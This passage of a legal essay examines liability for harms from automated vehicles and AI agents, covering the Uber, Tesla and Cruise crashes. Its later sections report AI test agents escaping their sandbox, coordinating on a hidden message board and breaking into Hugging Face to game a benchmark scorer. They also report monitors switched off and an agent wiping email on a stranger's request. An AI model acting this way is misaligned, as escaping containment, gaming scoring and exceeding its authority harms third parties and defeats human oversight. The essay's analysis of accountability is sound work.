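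The attorney's office in the county where Uber's test car killed a pedestrian had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county. The chief prosecutor there, Polk (2019), concluded in March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her letter gives no reasons. It recommends that an expert analyze the crash video to establish what a person in the driver's seat would have seen and when, and it returns the case to the first county. The NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's safety culture until November. It is therefore unclear whether Polk thought that nobody at Uber had behaved criminally or only that the evidence at the time could not prove that anyone had.

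Prosecutors charged the supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead in July 2023, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, while the television programme played on a second phone on the passenger seat. One of them argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car alone.

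In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore admitted to recklessness, a more serious state of mind than the original charge required, but she would have committed the same crime if the pedestrian had survived. Uber also exposed people to danger when it removed the second person from its cars. But it did so about five months before the crash, when no particular pedestrian was in the way, so it would be difficult to call that risk imminent.

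### Drivers who relied on Autopilot

On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged left a freeway at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light in Gardena, near Los Angeles, and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez died at the scene. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) report that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partly automated driving system.

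Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, which meant accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years of probation, including 90 days of house arrest. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that the case ended with an order for him to pay the victims' families. On the same day, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to improve the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention.

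The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that Tesla described Autopilot as able to stay in a lane, keep some distance from the cars in front and change lanes. That description does not include stopping at red lights, so a driver leaving a freeway had good reason to take over. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the outlet that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but also that there was no evidence that Riad, the driver, had intended to kill anyone. Lack of intent is a good reason for a lighter sentence, but it is no defence to a charge of gross negligence. Smith added that Tesla's engineers arguably should have known that drivers would trust the system too much.

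Prosecutors continue to bring such cases. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that a man faces trial for manslaughter after a Tesla using its driver-assistance system crashed into a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman. Chen's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator is also investigating.

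Prosecutors could charge these drivers with ordinary offences because each was at the wheel and had a duty to watch the road. A driverless taxi has nobody in that position.

### The Cruise crash

At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both moved towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman had started to cross against the signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and fled.

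*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses investigations that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what followed the crash. Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened | What the robotaxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 before | She crosses the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time and speeds up |
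| 4.8 before | She and the Nissan are on course to collide | Predicts both paths but does not consider a collision |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Captures the impact on camera |
| 2.0 before | She is still in contact with the Nissan | Stops tracking her, apart from brief detections |
| 0.78 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane | Speeds up slightly |
| 0.25 before | She is directly ahead | Orders braking and steering |
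| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | Prepares to pull over |
| 1.83 after | The robotaxi starts to drag her | Pulls over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | It stops with a wheel on her legs | Has ended the manoeuvre because a wheel was slipping |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

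The software's model had several gaps. It could track the woman and the Nissan separately but could not represent a collision between them, so it did not predict that she would end up in its own lane. After losing track of her, it did not account for the possibility that she was still nearby. A side camera captured her lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a trapped person. Koopman infers that nobody had trained it on images of legs sticking out from under a car.

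Cruise's software sensibly treated an unknown object ahead as a possible pedestrian and braked hard, whereas Uber's system in Tempe had treated unknown objects as stationary. But it then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over to the edge of the road. If it had classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise later acknowledged that a map error also contributed, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

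#### What could have prevented the dragging

The simplest remedy in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) is for the robotaxi to wait. The robotaxi contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre but started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Staff connected within five seconds, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. If the robotaxi had needed their permission to move after a collision that might involve a pedestrian, they could have kept it still.

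Koopman also argues that a supervisor in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash shows how badly people can watch a road, but even a distracted person would notice the car hitting somebody. The engineering consultants Cruise hired accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

City officials and emergency services had complained for months that Cruise's stalled robotaxis were blocking streets. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have led to the pullover rule, though the investigators' report does not confirm it.

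Cruise's staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". That is fair if the scenario includes the Nissan, the oncoming traffic and the exact path of the woman's body, but the kind of harm is much easier to foresee. People hit by cars sometimes end up in another lane or under another vehicle, and any developer could ask what its robotaxi would do next. A prosecutor would mainly want to know whether somebody at Cruise had asked this and accepted the risk, which Koopman could not tell from the report.

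### What Cruise was punished for

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run and test driverless cars. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites four legal grounds, two about whether the cars were safe and two about what Cruise had disclosed. The order on the testing permit (California DMV, 2023) says that the pullover increased the risk to the woman and may have injured her further. It also says that Cruise showed officials a video ending at the first stop and did not mention any further movement. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, concluded instead that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly.

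Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a reaction to the missing information than to the crash. But the department let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver in the car, which is easier to explain if the department also had doubts about how the car drove itself.

The suspension automatically ended Cruise's authority to carry passengers without a driver, according to the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) of the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state. The day after the crash, a Cruise employee had told one of the commission's analysts by phone that the car had stopped on impact and contacted remote assistance, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, then raised its offer to $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each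 of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. The commission accepted the settlement in June 2024. Regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation of the crash, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

Federal penalties followed later in 2024. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, required Cruise to pay $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and to accept at least two years of closer oversight. The only criminal charge was for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that Cruise had admitted the charge and would pay a $500,000 fine. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can pursue the charge in court only if Cruise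 breaks its promises, which include running a safety compliance programme.

The three payments come to $2,112,500, all for what Cruise told regulators or left out. No authority fined it for dragging the injured woman, but it reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, and it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. The suspension stopped its driverless service in California, and Cruise later cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

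A false report suits criminal law better than the driving does, because people write it at a known time and a prosecutor can find out what they knew. By the time Cruise sent its first written report to NHTSA, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Koopman cites messages in which two senior staff approved a draft that left out the dragging. Nobody had to work out who was responsible for a collision classifier or what its designers had foreseen.

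The same thing happens without automation. In 2015 General Motors, Cruise's parent company, agreed to forfeit $900 million for failing to disclose a deadly defect in its cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

Honesty after a crash is worth enforcing, because regulators cannot judge whether a fleet is safe if its operator hides what happened. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith calls the cover-up outrageous but objects to reducing the story to a driverless car that dragged a pedestrian. The human driver who hit her first also committed a serious offence by fleeing, and police had not caught that driver when Koopman wrote. Still, if Cruise had reported everything promptly, it might have paid no fines, although the woman's injuries would have been the same.

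### Offences aimed at the earlier decisions

Legislators could make it easier to punish a company for how it builds and runs its machines. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does this for deaths. A company is guilty if the way it organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior managers played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any one person was guilty of manslaughter, so the law suits cases where an engineer, a tester and a manager each made a small mistake. Uber's choice to run test cars with one supervisor and no safety division would at least have been worth investigating under such a law. The Cruise crash would fall outside it because the woman survived.

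Another approach is to put duties on named executives. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch have suggested that companies could designate a "Responsible Person" for an AI system, who would commit an offence by failing to carry out specified duties. American law already has something similar for food and medicines. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. California's rules for passenger carriers, which applied to Cruise, also make violations by an officer or employee a misdemeanour punishable by up to three months in jail.

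A named executive has a strong reason to ask whether anybody has tested the robot on seated people. But if a company named a junior employee instead, it would create another moral crumple zone. The duty is fair only if the person can delay a release and has the staff to find out whether a delay is needed.

A crime of unsafe deployment would punish the release, whether or not anyone got hurt. Britain has a general version in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their business as far as is reasonably practicable. Breaking this duty is a crime even without an accident, so prosecutors could in principle charge the robot companies in both Leeds and York, though they would be much more likely to hear about the Leeds case.

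Making the release itself a crime avoids the problem of timing, because the crime takes place when the company sends out the robot. It also removes much of the effect of luck. But every model is incomplete, so it is hard to decide which releases should be criminal. An offence of releasing a robot with a dangerous gap in its model would cover every developer. An offence of releasing one without carrying out specified tests would be clearer, but it would not cover dangers that the test writers had overlooked. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes a narrower approach. It criminalises withholding safety information about self-driving cars or giving false safety information, and treats the crime as more serious if somebody then dies or is seriously injured.

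#### Punishment without fault

The main objection to going beyond damages to criminal punishment is that it is unjust to punish people who did nothing wrong. Damages move a loss from the injured person to someone better able to bear it, whereas a criminal conviction condemns the defendant and may put them in prison. Hart argued that people should face punishment only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. An engineer who ran every sensible test had no such opportunity if the harm came from something nobody could have predicted.

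The objection to punishing the blameless is weaker for a company, which cannot go to prison and can treat a fine as a business expense. But punishing a blameless company would add condemnation without adding much reason to be careful, because civil liability can already make it pay. A fine also falls partly on shareholders and staff who had no say in the decision.

Canadian law offers a compromise. In 1978 its Supreme Court recognised offences for which the prosecutor does not have to prove fault, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable care. In 1985 it held that the state may not imprison anyone for an offence that allows no such defence. Under a rule like the 1978 one, the Leeds company would have to produce its test records and explain why every dummy was standing. The developer whose robot hit someone on a new kind of electric board could show what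 it had tested and how it was watching for new hazards, and should be acquitted.

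## Who answers when a general-purpose AI agent picks its own means?

A delivery robot only drives, steers and stops, so careful engineers can list most of the ways it might hurt someone, and its developer can use test records as a defence. Listing the possible harms is much harder for a general-purpose AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal with whatever software tools it can reach. If the delivery company asked such an agent to reduce late deliveries, the agent might send the robots out earlier. It might also change the promised delivery times, cancel orders from distant customers, or find a password to the city's traffic system and turn the lights green for the robots.

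The company chose the goal and left the steps to the agent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that such an agent may go wrong without malice, by pursuing its goal through methods beyond its authority.

The delivery robot hit someone because its model had no category for seated people. By contrast, the agent's model may well include the traffic system and correctly predict how green lights will affect deliveries. But the company's model of the agent is incomplete, because nobody there expected it to look for a password. Testing cannot cover every plan an agent might devise, so developers also limit what it can reach. An agent with no connection to the outside world cannot change the traffic lights, even if nobody anticipated that it might try, but this protects people only as long as the limits hold.

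### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant them to work without internet access or contact with each other. It ran the test without some of the safeguards its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents got out of their test environment and, over several days, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

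OpenAI says that "no human directed" these actions. No human chose the target, but people at OpenAI set the task, decided which safeguards to apply and started the tests.

OpenAI let three researchers examine what the agents had done, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and stealing answers was less important. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they had already found a way to produce the right flags by cheating. They expected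 the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, but it did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text. They had no remit to judge OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings explain the agents' behaviour much better than they explain the company's.

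Unlike the delivery robot, many of these agents had the harm in their model. They were closer to the robot that recognised the seated person and took the risk. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued, while a few others refused to take part. OpenAI lacked an accurate picture of how its agents would behave when a task had no honest solution, and it had helped to create that behaviour. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, which may have made them more likely to do it again.

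The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal, an account on another service, and OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The only Hugging Face customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem related to the benchmark, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

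Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its AI models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error, which left the tests connected to the internet although the AI models had been told they had no access. If an agent relied on what it was told, its model of the world contained no real organisations to harm, just as the delivery robot's contained no seated people. The people who set up the test would then bear more of the blame for the gap, since they supplied the false information.

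### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test AI models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, knowing the models were dangerous.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tests its AI models and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts companies,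 public bodies and people online at risk, and that its benefits to society do not justify that risk.

The nuisance claim is the bolder one. The agents reached only a handful of organisations, so the state has to rely heavily on what might happen next, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids. Courts differ on how far to extend nuisance law. Debevoise's *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024) describes a federal ruling on claims that social media companies had caused a mental health crisis by addicting young people. The judge allowed claims to proceed but dismissed those under the law of four states, not including California, whose highest courts had been reluctant to expand public nuisance.

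California is asking for court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of that size. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its AI models would probably matter more. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho also expects that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

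OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI also denies obstructing the state's investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

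#### What OpenAI could have foreseen

As with the person on the pavement, the answer depends on how broadly we describe the harm. Nobody could have predicted that these agents would attack this company on this date. A broad description makes the harm easier to foresee, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about cyberattacks that use AI. Those warnings show that the company took the subject seriously, but they are too general to help much here, because they would make almost any attack involving AI foreseeable. Relying on them would also make a company that published no warnings look more innocent.

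A fairer description is that agents being tested would leave their test environment and enter someone else's systems to get a better score. Evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen this grew over about two months.

The ExploitGym paper, whose sixteen authors included OpenAI researchers, came out on 11 May 2026. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, points out that the paper recorded agents looking for weaknesses other than the one they were supposed to use. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because it had used a different weakness. These were shortcuts on the assigned task, so by themselves they were only weak evidence that agents would attack an outside company.

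In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using a message board that the agents had improvised. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A further incident in early July led OpenAI to repair the weaknesses it knew about and restart the tests. By then it had direct evidence that agents could escape. It is easy to foresee that an agent assigned to hack something might hack a third party once it has unauthorised internet access.

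OpenAI's best defense is that nobody there had connected the evidence. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Similarly, what the Patriot's testers knew never reached its crews. Such a breakdown may excuse individual managers, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, and because the company decides who reports what to whom.

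OpenAI's public summary says that with hindsight some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which is close to an admission of carelessness. But the technical report that Axios quotes says only that they "could have" done so.

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, and nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate cyberattacks. They are evidence of what OpenAI knew in July only if it had discovered them by then. In June, for instance, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Myrow. If OpenAI learned of this at the time, the incident is the best evidence in the case, because it involved the same kind of harm. If OpenAI found out only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack, the incident shows that the danger was real but not that the company knew about it.

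Pusateri's point that every major laboratory has the same problem may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But it also makes the attack look more foreseeable, because an industry whose agents keep escaping has reason to expect another escape. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

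The state would also have to show that OpenAI could have done something about it, and much of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI itself. The company had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the July version might have done less well. OpenAI left out other safeguards so that it could measure how well the agents could hack, but monitoring would not have prevented that measurement.

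#### The European inquiry

The European Commission is asking whether OpenAI and Anthropic assessed and reduced the risks as the AI Act requires. It plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December 2026, though it may wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. So far it has only requested information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

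The Act has exemptions for research, and the companies could argue that these cover internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose AI models to evaluate and reduce the risks of developing them, and to report serious incidents. The Commission's approach has an advantage over a negligence claim, because a regulator does not have to prove that a company should have foreseen a particular attack before penalising it for never assessing the risk.

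### Whose intent counts as hacking?

*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that a person who did what the agents did would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of Future of Life told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out such an intrusion intentionally, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". A prosecutor would have difficulty establishing intent, because the Act mainly covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Cohen and colleagues say that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

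They suggest using a provision of the Act that covers recklessly causing damage. OpenAI ran AI models that it knew to be good at hacking, with reduced safeguards and a restricted link to the outside world, so a prosecutor could argue that it disregarded an obvious risk. But under this provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally, and OpenAI intended its agents to break into software inside the test, not into Hugging Face.

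Schneier asks how this differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause the damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged what would happen once it was there, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents in. A prosecutor might answer that after May and June OpenAI knew they would get out again, but knowing that an escape is quite likely is better evidence of carelessness than of intent to enter Hugging Face's computers.

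Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments before they remove safeguards, because such a record can be a defence to a charge of recklessness. It can also help the prosecution if it shows that someone described the danger accurately and approved the test anyway.

#### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Nobody doubted what the user wanted, but Amazon objected to the assistant visiting its website, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep it away while the case continued. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, cancelled that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user to be the one who accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win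 its hacking claim against Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that no appeals court had decided this question before.

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to criminal charges. It limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as through a claim for damages.

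The ruling could help OpenAI only a little. Perplexity could attribute the access to its users, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself. If the agents were tools, OpenAI was using them, which makes the access easier to attribute to the company but does not make it intentional. Perplexity's users asked the assistant to go to Amazon, but nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to go to Hugging Face.

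The law firm ZwillGen reads the ruling to mean that an AI agent cannot itself intentionally access a computer. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, says questions about an AI system's "intent" were irrelevant to it. Those questions become relevant when an agent chooses its own target. The agent cannot have the required intent and its user may not have it either, which leaves a responsibility gap in hacking law. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain, whose computer misuse law dates from 1990, should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Like a crime of unsafe deployment, this offence would not require intent to attack anyone.

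In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead, since the court noted that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle, and it visits a shop that bans AI agents. The agent chose the shop, and the user may never have heard of the ban. Goldman also expects courts to look harder at what the provider does to help and, at some unclear point, to treat the provider as the one acting.

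### Owners, strangers and other agents

The cases so far have each involved one company or one user. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts, files and a chat service, and could run commands on a computer. Some tried to make the agents misbehave. The study describes eleven cases, and in several it is hard to tell whose instructions the agent was following.

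In one case, someone who was not the agent's owner told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its local email setup instead. The owner had not asked for this, and the original message was still on the email provider's server. At least four parties contributed:

- The stranger asked for a deletion, but not for that one.
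- The owner gave the agent access to the email account without limiting whose requests it would follow.
- The developer of the agent software let it run powerful commands.
- The developer of the AI model had trained it in a way that made it willing to take such a drastic step for a stranger.

The stranger, the owner and the two developers are not equally to blame, although each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the loss. The stranger could hardly have guessed what the agent would do, and an ordinary owner may not have known that it would obey strangers. The two developers were in a better position to find out, and to require the owner's approval before the agent destroyed anything. If the stranger had known about the weakness and used it to harm the owner, most of the blame would shift to the stranger, but the developers would still have to explain why the weakness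 was so easy to exploit.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when one agent's output becomes another's instructions. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code there. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues also found that one agent had coordinated much of the earlier work on tricking the scorer. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received assignments from it, directly or through others.

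A court judging people would want to know who gave the orders, who obeyed and who refused, but that matters much less here because one company ran all the agents. Removing any one of the 700 might have changed nothing, but OpenAI could have stopped them all. The case would be much harder if the agent that wrote "GO" belonged to a bank and the agent that obeyed it to a delivery company. The delivery company would be at fault for running an agent that takes orders from strangers. The bank might be at fault too, but only if it should have known that its agent gave such orders. Without a record of the messages, neither the injured party nor the two companies could show what had happened.

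### Attributing the agent's conduct

The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose attributing an AI agent's conduct to people and firms. An employer's liability covers a careless courier but not a robot. Attribution would address this because a court could treat the robot's turn, or the agent's use of a stolen password, as something the company did. California already bars defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, but attribution goes further because it would let the court judge the AI's conduct as the company's own.

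The main objection to attribution is that many laws require intention or knowledge as well as conduct. A court could attribute the entry into Hugging Face's systems to OpenAI and still find no intention to enter them. It could also attribute the agent's reasoning to OpenAI, so that the words "arguably unauthorized" counted as the company's own knowledge, but that would mean convicting people of something none of them knew about or wanted. Attribution therefore works better for compensation than for punishment. It also needs a rule for deciding who is responsible when several people are involved. In the email case, attributing the deletion to the owner would make the victim responsible for the loss.

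#### Agents as owned animals

Work at Harvard compares AI agents to owned animals, which also act on their own, can do damage and cannot be sued. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes such animals dangerous. A dog's owner was traditionally strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was unusually dangerous, but many American states now hold owners liable even for a first bite.

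The comparison with animals fits OpenAI well. An agent built and tested for hacking is more like a tiger than a spaniel, so a court could hold the company liable without asking whether it had been careless. Even if the court treated the agents like dogs, the escapes in May and June would count as earlier bites, which warn an owner that a dog is dangerous. The rule would be less strict for someone whose shopping assistant had never caused trouble.

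But people know roughly what a tiger will do wherever its owner takes it, whereas the same AI model can be far more or less dangerous depending on its instructions and safeguards. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its public product and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A court would have to decide whether to classify the model or the particular arrangement in which somebody used it. Classifying the arrangement seems better, but it loses the simplicity that made the animal rule attractive. Ownership is also less clear, because a developer can change an agent's character overnight with an update after selling it, which a breeder cannot do to a dog. If an update made an agent dangerous, it would be odd to make the customer pay just for owning it.

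Both proposals mostly take effect after someone has suffered harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that relying on liability alone is inadequate and in some respects "perverse", partly because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. For example, OpenAI reported 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, and that number is now one of the most quoted facts in the case against it. A company that kept worse records might have had fewer incidents to report. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. Under that system, an inspector could have asked OpenAI in June why its monitors were not running on the hacking tests.
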